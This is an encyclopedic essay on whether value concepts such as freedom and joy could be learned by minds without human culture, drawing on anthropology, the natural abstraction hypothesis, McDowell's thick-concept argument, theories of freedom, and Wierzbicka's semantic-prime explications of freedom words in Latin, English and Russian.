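# Can value concepts such as freedom and joy be conveyed to minds without human culture?

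## What the question asks

Value concepts, such as freedom, joy, fairness and courage, are the concepts people use to name what they think is worth having or protecting. Philosophers, anthropologists and linguists have long disagreed about how much of such a concept all humans share and how much is specific to one people and its history. The disagreement became practical when engineers began to build artificial minds and wanted them to respect human values, because a machine that cannot tell who is free can do little with an instruction to protect people's freedom.

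Suppose a teacher has a pupil that perceives, remembers and learns well but has never lived in a human society. The teacher explains joy by pointing to a child whose mother has just come home, a team that has won a match, and an old man hearing a song from his youth. The pupil might reasonably conclude that joy is a kind of noise or reunion. More examples will correct these guesses, and the teacher can add that joyful people feel something good, which helps if the pupil has feelings itself. Freedom is harder to teach, because an opened cage, a released prisoner and a Sunday without work have nothing visible in common. "Being able to do what one wants" covers all three, but then the pupil asks about a worker who may leave his employer at any time and never does because of a debt, and the teacher's own neighbours disagree about whether he is free.

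A concept's culture-independent core is the part of its meaning that does not vary with the language or society of the person who has it. The pupil could learn this part from any teacher, in any language. A concept is parochial if its content depends on one culture's history and practices. The meaning of a value word may well be partly culture-independent and partly parochial, and the proportions may differ between freedom and joy.

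The importance of conveying value concepts is debatable. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means making an agent's objectives agree reliably with those of the people it acts for. The argument starts from a familiar problem in economics, in which a car owner relies on a mechanic who has different interests and knows things about the car that the owner doesn't. With complete information, the owner could write a contract that left the mechanic no room to cheat, so the main problem is the owner's lack of information. Solving it takes communication, and LaCroix argues that only language can convey enough information about complicated matters. That last claim is open to doubt, since a machine might learn a good deal about people's values by watching what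 they choose. Even if the argument succeeds, a sentence about freedom informs only a listener who already has the concept or can form it.

### Three claims

People who call a concept "universal" may mean any of three things:

1. Universality: every human culture has the concept.
2. Biology: human bodies and brains produce the concept, whatever the culture.
3. Convergence: any capable learner of the world would arrive at the concept, human or not.

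Only convergence would assure the teacher of success with every possible pupil, and neither universality nor biology is enough to establish it.

The concept of luck seems to be universal among humans but not necessary for every learner. The anthropologist Donald Brown has collected hundreds of features found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, and his *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004) counts concepts of luck among them. A learner that had to predict dice or radioactive decay would need the concept of probability. Luck also involves sorting chance events by whether they turn out well for somebody. A learner would have no reason to sort them that way if nothing turned out well or badly for it and it took no interest in those for whom things did.

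Sweetness is the clearest case from biology. Sugar, the artificial sweeteners sucralose and aspartame, and a protein called brazzein all taste sweet to people. According to the review *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, a single receptor detects them all because it has several sites where different molecules can bind. A chemist who couldn't taste them and classified substances by structure would have no reason to group a sugar with a protein. Even another mammal can miss the category. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that domestic cats have an otherwise working sense of taste but do not prefer sugars and may be unable to detect their sweetness. It attributes this to a receptor gene that no longer works in cats.

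By studying the human receptor, the visiting chemist could still predict which substances people will call sweet. So when convergence fails, a learner may be able to acquire the concept by studying human beings, and the teacher's task is then to point the learner to the right facts about people. Joy might be such a concept.

A trait can also be universal among humans without being inborn. Brown traces universals to three sorts of cause: very old and useful practices that spread with early humans, physical facts that every culture reflects, and the human mind itself. Cooking is an example of an old practice, and it could be found everywhere without anyone having an inborn idea of it. Words for kin reflect the facts of sexual reproduction. Minds without human culture could plausibly arrive at the same concepts, since any patient observer of a sexually reproducing species could work out who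 is whose parent.

Colour is a warning against guessing. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested macaques, whose eyes and brains encode colour as human ones do. The monkeys had no colour categories in common, although one had a private category of its own, and the researchers infer that shared categories depend on something further, such as language. Yet *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that colour categories arose in an artificial system whose only task was to recognise objects. Human colour vision is apparently not enough to produce the human categories, and a learner without it may form colour categories all the same. (People chose the objects that such a network learns to recognise, so it is not a pure case of a learner left alone with the world.)

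*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a general reason to doubt that different minds would arrive at the same concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and which one a mind uses depends on its needs and how it is built, so many human concepts might look parochial to an alien observer. The essay's example of a concept made for a purpose is the pawn in chess. People would group certain bits of wood as pawns only in order to play, but anyone who plays has to group them that way. Freedom could be a similar concept on a larger scale. A solitary mind that nobody could obstruct might never need it, whereas a mind living among others who can stop it from doing what it wants would need something close to it. Researchers who expect more agreement between minds speak of natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at because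 of how the world is structured.

### Grasping, holding and naming

Grasping a concept means being able to apply it correctly to new cases, whether or not one cares about what it names. Holding a value means being moved to act by what the concept names. A swindler, for example, can grasp trust very well without valuing it. *Alien values*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, denies that any rule requires minds to value "life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness". That claim is about holding values, and it leaves open whether minds without these values could learn to tell a free person from an unfree one.

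Research on psychopathy, a disorder marked by callousness and reduced guilt and empathy, suggests that humans too can grasp a value without holding it. One study states its result in its title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. A later one, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, discusses the possible explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, though, examined judgments about causing emotional distress separately from those about physical harm, and found that psychopathy does affect the judgments about distress. Its explanation is that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply by reasoning alone. If that is right, a mind that lacks a feeling may handle the textbook cases of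 a concept but misjudge those that depend on the feeling. The risk seems greater for joy, which is a feeling, than for freedom, which a person can have without feeling anything in particular.

Having a concept is also different from having a word for it. Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, has no separate words for disgust and anger. In *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories*, Sauter and colleagues (2011) showed emotional faces to speakers of Yucatec Maya and speakers of German. When asked to name the expressions freely, the Germans used different words for disgust and anger, and the Maya speakers did not. In a second task, participants saw a face and had to match it after a delay. The faces came from series that changed gradually from one emotion to another, so the experimenters could test whether people told two faces apart more easily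 when a category boundary lay between them. Both groups did, and the effect was as strong for the Maya speakers as for the Germans.

Other psychologists give words a larger role. The review *The role of language in emotion* describes experiments that impaired people's access to the meanings of emotion words. Those people then saw scowls, frowns and wrinkled noses as merely unpleasant, rather than as anger, sadness or disgust. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding about Maya speakers, who lack a pair of labels. The people in the experiments had lost access to the knowledge behind the labels, which may well impair their perception of emotion in a way that lacking a label does not.

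The bare unpleasantness left to those people is one end of a scale that psychologists call valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. A second scale, activation (also called arousal), measures how aroused or calm the body is. Joy is pleasant and usually high in activation, while contentment is pleasant and low in activation. Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in activation and gloom is low. Neither scale measures what a feeling is about, so the two alone can't be used to distinguish joy at a birth from excitement at a bet. Freedom can't be placed on either scale because it isn't a feeling, although feeling free can.

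Vocabulary can also mislead in the other direction. *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, a study of sounds such as laughs and screams, points out that speakers of different languages agree more when they compare household utensils directly than their names for the utensils would suggest. It concludes that a distinction in words can neither prove nor refute a universal distinction in concepts. Having a concept is also different from living with the thing it describes. As Brown observes, every people has a language with a grammar, but not every people has an idea of grammar, and universals that people are aware of are probably much rarer than universals they simply exhibit. Similarly, some people in a society may be able to come and go as they like while others cannot, without anyone there having formed a general notion of freedom.

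### Four kinds of mind

The pupil in the opening case could be any of several beings, and they differ in what they share with the teacher.

A person from an unfamiliar society shares nearly everything with us except customs and language. Brown mentions the documentary *First Contact*, which includes footage Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s when they entered a New Guinea highland valley that no outsider had reached. The two groups differed strikingly, but they also had much in common that borrowing could hardly explain. Conveying joy to someone from an unfamiliar society tests universality and, to some extent, biology, but it cannot test convergence. It is also not always easy. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* found a stark contrast in how often speakers of Polish and of Maniq, the language of a foraging people in southern Thailand, used words for mental states,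 so pointing at a smile may not lead every learner to think about feelings.

An extraterrestrial would share neither body nor history with whoever tried to teach it these concepts. *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, like the ones a species must solve to build spaceships. An alien that is intelligent in this sense has goals and meets obstacles, which is some of the material for a concept of freedom, but the definition doesn't require it to enjoy anything.

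A model trained on no human text would be the nearest thing to an alien that people can build, and at least one company is trying to build something like it. David Silver, who worked on several of Google DeepMind's game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in Ineffable, says the company aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, notes that chess players have called the play of AlphaZero, one of the systems Silver worked on, "alien", though its odd moves often prove brilliant. Humans still influence such systems. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring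 veterans from Google DeepMind*, the person training the system sets the reward, and chess itself is a human invention. If such a system formed a concept of freedom, a critic could still ask whether its designers had built the concept into the game.

The remaining candidate is the language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which people most often have in mind when they ask the question. It is not a mind without human culture, because it learns from human writing and then from people's ratings of its answers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program breaks an enormous body of human-written text into words and estimates how probable different long sequences of words are. It can then predict which words come next, and so produce text of its own. Afterwards, large numbers of people rate its answers,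 and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The article also claims that such models are not agents. That claim looks dated now that companies use them to carry out long tasks unaided, but the account of what goes into the models does not depend on it.

The model represents each word or text as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists had only two numbers, "joy" might be (0.9, 0.8), "delight" (0.9, 0.7) and "invoice" (0.1, -0.6). Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Because people use "joy" and "delight" in similar contexts, these adjustments make the two lists more alike. The similarity between lists therefore reflects how people have used the words.

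A language model that correctly sorts new cases of freedom may well have grasped the concept, but it learned it from millions of human writers, so its success is weak evidence for convergence. One can still ask whose concept it has learned. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) argues that the cultural patterns in a model's output are recognisable but unstable, and that they come from data pooled across the whole world and from the training that follows. On that account, the model does not belong to any one culture.

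### Kinds of evidence

Most of the available evidence comes from humans or from machines that learned from them, so it bears more on universality than on convergence. The table includes evidence from semantic primes and from colexification. Semantic primes are word meanings, such as GOOD or WANT, that some linguists believe exist in every language and cannot be defined in simpler words. Colexification is the use of one word for two concepts that other languages name separately.

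| Evidence | Universality | Biology | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Little | Little | Yes, but only by reasoning |
| Definitions in semantic primes | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Databases of colexification | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Untranslatable words and the history of translation | Yes, mainly by supplying possible exceptions | No | No |
| Statistics of large text collections | Yes, for languages with enough text | No | No |
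| Surveys of values | Partly; they record what people hold more than what they grasp | No | No |
| Field experiments | Yes | Yes, if unconnected societies respond alike | No |
| Internals of language models | Partly, across the languages in the training text | No | Weakly, because the models learn from human text |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | No | No | Only if someone answers |

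## Would any learner arrive at human value concepts?

Nobody has tested whether a mind without human culture would form a concept like freedom or joy, so both sides rely mainly on argument. Moral philosophers began debating around 1980 whether an outsider could learn a community's value words without understanding its concerns. Since about 2020, AI safety researchers have debated whether any capable learner would form the concepts that humans use. Both debates depend on whether cases of freedom or joy belong together because of something in the world or because people group them that way.

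### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the information about something and keeps what helps with prediction. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would a bird or a robot in the same garden. It doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise overwhelms such tiny effects before they reach anything else.

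The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) describes balls bouncing around in a box, which is a simple model of a gas. Any uncertainty about how the balls started grows until an observer has no idea where a given ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so they are all that anyone can use for long-range prediction. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

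1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

The reason to expect different learners to arrive at similar concepts is that none can keep track of everything, and most ways of discarding information leave a useless summary. Little of the information about one part of the world matters far away, so learners with different aims end up needing much the same summaries.

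Jenner and colleagues point out that the hypothesis also depends on the available abstractions being separate from one another. One learner might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If every weighted sum were equally useful, there would be an endless series of concepts, each slightly different from the next. A learner could then settle on a concept that matches freedom in ordinary cases but differs from it in a few important ones. Defenders of the hypothesis compare the problem to finding clusters in a scatter of points. Different methods may find six small clusters or two large ones, and may disagree slightly about the edges, but they don't find every possible grouping in between.

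Some everyday evidence comes from how quickly children learn words. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell work out how hard this would be for a learner with no prior idea of what words are likely to mean. Suppose a child sees images made of a million bits, each 0 or 1. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a word could in principle apply to any set of them, so it has 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. A yes-or-no example rules out about half of the remaining meanings at best, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Real children often need only a few, and sometimes one, so they must have a fairly short list of likely meanings before they hear the word.

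That list could come from the structure of the world, as the hypothesis says, or from the brain that all humans share. One reader of the post compared word learning to looking for a friend who could be anywhere in the galaxy and has sent only the message "the moon". The message is enough if both people come from Earth. Jenner and colleagues accept that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds. They find the evidence from artificial networks mixed, because AlphaZero learned some human chess concepts, but networks of the same design can represent the same task differently.

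Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind's concept is certain to translate into another's. They imagine two learners who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Translation is guaranteed if the hidden variable meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Suppose the hidden variable is a flower's species. Mediation means that once you know the species, knowing the length of the petals doesn't help you predict their width any better. Redundancy means that you can still identify the species if you ignore any one measurement.

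In the 2024 post, Lorell tested this on about 150 irises, with four measurements each, by running the same clustering program twice from different starting points. The two runs agreed closely. The cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other. But both runs used the same program and the same measurements, and a human and an alien might share neither.

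### What people value, and valuing it

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will develop a simple internal representation of human values. It argues that the concept of a tree summarises the information about one tree that is relevant to distant trees, and that the concept of a human does the same for humans. Humans "have values" in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans should include their values as one part.

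Wentworth later narrowed the claim. In a comment on another researcher's summary from December 2021, he said he meant the inputs to human values, which are the things people care about. The 70% had covered that claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he now put the figure at 85% or more. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave his trousers, windows and trees as examples of what he cares about, rather than fluctuations in quantum fields. In another comment he said he was agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and admitted that the 2020 essay had explained the distinction between values and their inputs badly. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

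Freedom fits the distinction between what people value and how they value it fairly well. Whether a prisoner has left the prison is a fact about the world that people care about. Joy fits less well, because people want joy and also use it to tell what is worth wanting. A high probability that learners would arrive at concepts for the things people value therefore doesn't automatically apply to joy.

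A reply to Wentworth distinguishes two ways a concept could be natural. Most civilisations would have a concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body on their own, but any that dealt with humans would soon need a shorthand for it. The reply argues that human values are like the human shape. If so, an outsider could learn to predict joy by studying people, as it can with sweetness.

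### Concepts that depend on the learner

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole approach in the comments on the semantics post. In his view, a child's brain forms concepts from what it senses before it attaches words to them. He doubted that anyone could describe those concepts better than as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. His examples included "behind", which implies a viewer in a certain place, and "contaminate", which implies someone with preferences. Saying "I'm feeling down" relies on a listener who can connect moods with directions in space.

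Wentworth accepted some of this. He replied that artificial vision networks also learn to detect edges, so visual concepts may require sight but not a human brain. He found the objection much more convincing for value-loaded words such as "contaminate". He wrote that an alien might still form such concepts in order to model humans, but it would probably have to model much of the human learning algorithm to do so.

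How much of the algorithm the alien needs must depend on the word. Most people think petrol contaminates tap water but the same amount of fluoride doesn't. A learner can't classify these cases from chemistry alone, but it can if it also knows that people want to drink the water and stay healthy, even if it doesn't care about anyone's health. Joy requires more, because the learner would have to predict what gives people that feeling. A good model of human wants may not be enough for that, since people often get what they wanted and feel little.

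*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a rival account of why different minds form similar concepts. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, which is why squid look different. Likewise, the essay argues, learners that face similar pressures in similar surroundings will converge on similar concepts, but the agreement can break down when their design or training changes. An ordinary image classifier recognises apples as people do until someone adds faint noise to the picture, and then it confidently labels the apple a toaster. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers at several resolutions are much harder to fool. To make one mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attacker has to turn the elephant green and add spikes, which makes it look more like a dinosaur to people too.

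The essay also offers a guess about which concepts visiting aliens would share with us. All of them should know arithmetic, geometry and cause and effect. Those that lived at our scale and acted in similar environments should also have concepts like agents, tools, obstacles and boundaries. Only those that studied Earth or learned from human data would have the concepts of smiles, money and promises. On this account, a learner would already have much of what it needs to understand freedom before it met us, but it would acquire the concept of joy only by studying Earth or learning from human data.

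The disagreement extends to moral goodness. One speaker in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* claims that recent language models have grasped a natural abstraction of "Good", whereas earlier ones only mirrored human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats this as an open question, because a model's idea of goodness could match ours in nearly every ordinary case and still diverge under strong optimisation, as in the apple example. Good behaviour in ordinary cases is consistent with both views. The models also learned from human writing, so even a real grasp of goodness wouldn't show that a learner without human culture would arrive at the same concept.

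### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. A natural theory is that such a concept has two parts, a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. Someone who calls a man brave would then be saying that he faces danger for a purpose, and approving of it. If the theory is right, an outsider who learns only the description can always use the word correctly.

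In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell doubted that one can always separate the descriptive part of a value concept from the evaluative part. A soldier who holds his post, a clerk who reports her employer's fraud and a patient who asks to hear the worst are all brave, but their acts have little in common when described in neutral terms. Running into a burning house to save a hat resembles a firefighter's work much more closely than the clerk's report does, but most people would call it foolish. McDowell grants that two situations exactly alike in every neutral respect must also be alike in value, but it doesn't follow that brave acts share some neutral feature that other acts lack. An outsider who knew only the neutral facts could memorise every act the community had called brave and still not know whether to call the next act brave.

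McDowell accepts that someone could predict how a community will use a value word without sharing the community's admiration. He rejects the idea that the person could do this without even trying to make sense of that admiration. This is a weaker claim than the one sometimes attributed to him, that only people who share a community's values can apply its words. In the terms used here, McDowell allows that people can grasp a concept without holding the value, but denies that they can grasp it from neutral facts about the cases alone.

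Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) replied to arguments of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. People learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with each other. This success would be inexplicable if the examples had nothing in common, so learners must be picking up a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the pattern must be descriptive, even if nobody can put it into words.

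A follower of McDowell can accept that there is a pattern but say that only those who understand the concern behind the word can see it. Human children nearly always have human concerns, so their success doesn't show how a learner without them would do. The calculation about children and images strengthens this answer, because a few examples are enough only for a learner that already has the right meaning among the few it is considering. A descriptive pattern could exist and still be hopeless to find from examples.

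But the outsider can study people's concerns as well as the examples. Those concerns are also facts about the world, and a learner that watches what people fear, forgive and boast about can use them to predict people's words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that there is a pattern, provided that its description can include people's reactions, though McDowell also seems right that a learner who saw only the acts would often miss it. Byrnes and Wentworth reached a similar conclusion, that an alien can learn our value-loaded words if it models us in enough detail.

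### Freedom as a test case

Freedom looks easier for the outsider to learn than bravery, because a definition such as "nobody stops the creature from doing what it wants" contains no praise. But Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free meant only getting what one wants, a slave could become free by learning to want less. The definition should instead depend on what the slave could do if he wanted to. Understanding that still requires only a grasp of agents, wants and obstacles.

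It is harder to decide which obstacles count as limits on freedom. David Miller (1983), in *Constraints on Freedom*, imagines a person trapped in a room. If the wind blew the door shut, nobody has made the person unfree, but an enemy who shut it on purpose has. A caretaker who was supposed to check the room and forgot falls between these cases. Miller argues that an obstacle limits freedom when someone is morally responsible for it. To apply this test, a learner would need to know what the caretaker owed the trapped person, and such obligations vary between societies.

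Hillel Steiner's *Individual Liberty* (1975) avoids the problem with a stricter definition, on which people are unfree to do something only if others make it impossible for them. An outsider could apply this without knowing anything about duties. But it implies that someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint was free to keep it, since the threat made refusing dangerous, not impossible. Most people would disagree, so this neutral definition leaves out part of what "unfree" ordinarily means.

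Of the two conditions for guaranteed translation, mediation and redundancy, redundancy holds for some cases of unfreedom but not others. A prisoner's situation meets it well, because an observer could overlook the walls, the guards, the fixed timetable or the refused requests and still know from the other signs that the person was not free. The signs conflict for a worker who never leaves his employer because of a debt. No law or lock holds him, yet he stays where he doesn't want to be. An observer who overlooked the debt would reach a different answer about whether he is free, so two learners are not guaranteed to classify him alike.

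McDowell's argument therefore seems to apply fully to the edges of the concept of freedom but hardly at all to its core. Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in *From Freedom to Liberty* (2001). He started from "primitive freedom", which is roughly not being obstructed by other people's coercion in pursuing what one wants. He argued that liberty as a political value is more than this, and that understanding it requires knowing how particular societies came to have it.

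Williams had already argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an outsider who lives with a community can learn to anticipate how its members will use a thick concept without ever adopting their values. But he agrees with McDowell that the observer must use imagination to grasp what the concept is for. The observer may also be unable to use the word sincerely himself. Williams compares this to school slang that only pupils may use. A visitor can know which building a slang name refers to without being entitled to use the name.

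An outsider needs enough imagination to see the point of a word, and this will require different things for freedom and joy. Any learner with goals has some experience of failing to reach them, so it should be able to see the point of not being stopped. The point of joy is how it feels, so a learner without feelings would have to work from what joyful people say and do, and research on psychopathy suggests that this risks error.

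### What each side expects of human languages

If freedom is a natural abstraction, unrelated languages should have ways of picking out roughly the same cases. Some might lack a single word for it, just as people have no word for snow until they encounter it, and some might divide it more finely than others. But few words should cover part of freedom and part of something else. A translator should also need only a few examples to explain a word for freedom.

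McDowell thinks the boundaries of a value word depend on the concerns of the people who use it. If he is right, two societies that care about different things should have value words that group cases differently, and no neutral phrase in one language should exactly match a value word in the other. Foreigners who learn such a word from examples should make mistakes with new cases until somebody explains the point of it. But if Donald Davidson was right that nobody could recognise a completely untranslatable language as a language, these failures can only be partial.

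Both sides can explain agreement between languages. All humans dislike being tied up and enjoy seeing their friends, so McDowell would also expect the words for such things to overlap. Disagreement is more informative, so Jenner and colleagues think psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against universal abstractions than for them. If humans, whose brains are nearly identical, divide up a value in incompatible ways, an alien is unlikely to arrive at any particular version of it.

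Wentworth suggested on the AXRP podcast that persistent confusion about a word is another sign that it has no natural abstraction behind it. The confusion arises because no two people who use the word have quite the same concept. Freedom could be such a word, since Berlin mentioned that historians of ideas had recorded more than two hundred senses of it. Another possibility is that people agree that prisoners are unfree but disagree about debtors. In that case, words for freedom in different languages should apply to captivity and slavery in the same way, but differ in how they apply to debts, duties and what a government may forbid.

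## Defining freedom and joy with semantic primes

A dictionary is a poor guide to whether words for freedom in different languages apply to the same cases. An English speaker who looks up the Russian word *svoboda* finds "freedom", but doesn't learn whether Russian speakers would use their word in the same way. Speakers of the two languages might agree about whether a captive is free, for example, but disagree about a debtor. English dictionaries define freedom as liberty or independence, and those words raise the same questions.

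The Polish-Australian linguist Anna Wierzbicka has worked for decades on a way round this problem, much of that time with her Australian colleague Cliff Goddard. They write definitions using a small set of very simple meanings that they believe every language can express. These meanings and the rules for combining them make up the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, or NSM. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Universal communication* calls it a miniature language of 65 words and phrases.

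### The primes

A definition explains a word using other words, so anyone who tries to define every word will eventually define in a circle. Wierzbicka (1997), in *Understanding Cultures through Their Key Words*, quotes a mock definition by Blaise Pascal: "Light is the luminary movement of luminous bodies." It is useless to a reader who doesn't already know what light is. Wierzbicka concludes that people can understand one another only because some meanings, the semantic primes, are clear without any definition. She assumes that these are innate and that all human groups therefore share them.

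The list has grown as linguists have tried it on more languages. Wierzbicka proposed 13 primes in 1972 and nearly 60 in 1997. Goddard and Ye (2014), in *Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures*, give 65, which appear below in slightly broader groups.

| Group | Primes |
|---|---|
| People and things | I, YOU, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, SOMETHING, BODY, KIND, PART |
| Picking out and counting | THIS, THE SAME, OTHER, ONE, TWO, SOME, ALL, MUCH, LITTLE |
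| Evaluating and describing | GOOD, BAD, BIG, SMALL |
| Mind | WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, THINK, KNOW, SEE, HEAR |
| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions and events | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE |
| Being and belonging | THERE IS, BE SOMEWHERE, BE SOMEONE OR SOMETHING, BE SOMEONE'S |
| Life | LIVE, DIE |
| Time | NOW, BEFORE, AFTER, WHEN, MOMENT, FOR SOME TIME, A LONG TIME, A SHORT TIME |
| Place | HERE, WHERE, NEAR, FAR, ABOVE, BELOW, INSIDE, SIDE, TOUCH |
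| Logic, degree and likeness | CAN, IF, BECAUSE, NOT, MAYBE, VERY, MORE, LIKE |

Seven of these primes matter most for value words. GOOD and BAD express evaluation. WANT, DO and CAN express what people want and whether they can get it. FEEL refers to experience, and PEOPLE allows a definition to mention attitudes that many people share.

A prime is a meaning, so the same English word may express it in one sentence and not in another. The word "move" expresses the prime MOVE in "I couldn't move" but not in "Her words moved me". In many languages the word for FEEL can also mean "taste" or "smell". The primes are also supposed to combine in the same ways in every language. Wierzbicka's example is "I want to do this", which matches a Russian sentence part by part even though the two languages' grammars differ greatly. Linguists have drawn up tables of primes for about 30 languages from many families,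 though not everyone accepts that every language has them all.

### Writing and testing an explication

An explication is a definition written as a short text made of primes. In the Academy's article, the explication of "somebody lied" is that this person said something to someone else, knew it was not true, and said it because they wanted the other person to think it was true. Although "lie" is a thick concept, the explication puts the evaluation in a separate final line, which is that people think it is bad to do something like this.

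Goddard and Ye admit that no mechanical procedure produces explications. The analyst drafts one and revises it many times until it meets three conditions. It must use only permitted words in permitted combinations, hold together as a text, and pass a substitution test. In this test, the explication replaces the word it defines in real sentences, and native speakers should find that each sentence still makes sense and has the same implications.

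One of Wierzbicka's examples is the sentence "You have my full liberty to publish them", from Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones* (1749). Her explication of the older sense of "liberty" fits this sentence, which then means roughly that you can think that you can publish them if you want to, and you don't have to think that you can't because someone might not want it. Her explication of the modern word "freedom" would add that it is bad if anyone cannot think this, as if everybody had a right to publish the papers. That addition is wrong here, and indeed nobody would write "my full freedom to publish them".

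Some explications would be too long to follow if they contained only primes, so analysts also use semantic molecules, which are words that they could define in primes but use as they are. Wierzbicka uses "country" this way when she explicates the Polish word for freedom. She acknowledges that the meaning of "country" is quite complex, so a learner who had never heard of countries would need further explanation.

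Goddard and Ye regard explications as hypotheses, and NSM researchers have often revised them. The linguist Bert Peeters suggested several improvements in his review of Wierzbicka's 1997 book.

### Freedom in four languages

The book's chapter on freedom explicates nine meanings from Latin, English, Russian and Polish, not counting a possible second sense of the Latin word. In all nine explications, someone thinks a certain thought about their own life. The explications differ in the thought and in what they add about it.

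Latin *libertas* was the condition of a person who was not a slave. Such a person can think "when I do something I do it because I want to do it", and not because someone else has given an order. The explication also includes the idea that this is good for the person. *Libertas* still allowed for some restraint. Cicero defined it as the ability to live as you want, but also wrote that it consists in laws. In one of his letters, he wrote that the Greeks believed they had received *libertas* because they could settle matters among themselves under their own laws.

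The modern English word *freedom* has the longest explication. A free person can think "if I want to do something I can do it", and knows that nobody else can forbid it just because they don't want it to happen. The person also doesn't have to do what he or she doesn't want to do, and nobody else can insist. All this is good for the person. The final line, that it is bad if someone cannot think this, makes freedom a right that everybody should have, where otherwise it could be a privilege of the few.

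Wierzbicka's main evidence for the lines about other people is the phrase "freedom from". English speakers talk about freedom from persecution or interruption, whereas *libertas* could not take such a complement. Shakespeare could write of freedom from folly, but she argues that in modern English the phrase suits only things that other people do to us. She accepts "freedom from hunger" because it implies that other people are to blame for the hunger, which is close to David Miller's test of moral responsibility. She rejects "freedom from illness" as bad English. That seems too strict, because animal welfare campaigners ask for freedom from disease, although they may assume that somebody is responsible for the animals.

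*Freedom* once meant only that a person can do what he wants and doesn't have to think that he can't. An author wrote in 1633 that Alexander the Great would rule "with great freedom and absoluteness", that is, without considering himself bound by anyone's wishes. The older sense of *liberty* was similar, except that the person didn't have to worry that somebody might object. That sense survives in the expression "to take the liberty". Today *liberty* is mostly a political word, meaning that everyone can do what they want to do because they think it is good, that nobody can forbid it, and that everyone thinks this is good. The word is also much rarer now. Wierzbicka counts roughly 100 uses per million words in Shakespeare, but 10 per million in COBUILD, a large collection of modern English.

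Russian *svoboda* can describe a manner of acting as well as a condition. In Wierzbicka's examples, a pupil who knows the subject answers the teacher with *svoboda*, and an aeroplane winds round the clouds with it. English speakers would call this ease. Wierzbicka compares the idea to a baby just unwrapped from swaddling clothes. In her explication, a person with *svoboda* can do what he wants and doesn't have to think that what other people do or say prevents him from doing it *as* he wants. This makes him feel something good, and the explication is the only one of the nine that contains FEEL.

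Another Russian word for freedom, *volja*, also means "will". The freedom it describes includes being able to go where one likes. Wierzbicka connects it with serfdom, which bound peasants to the land. Under Peter the Great, peasants could not leave their squire's estate without written permission, and the authorities hunted those who ran away. In the older sense of *volja*, nobody can forbid a person to act or to leave. In the Soviet period, the word came to mean life outside the prisons and labour camps, so the explication of this later sense contrasts the person with others who cannot do what they want or go where they want because someone doesn't want them to.

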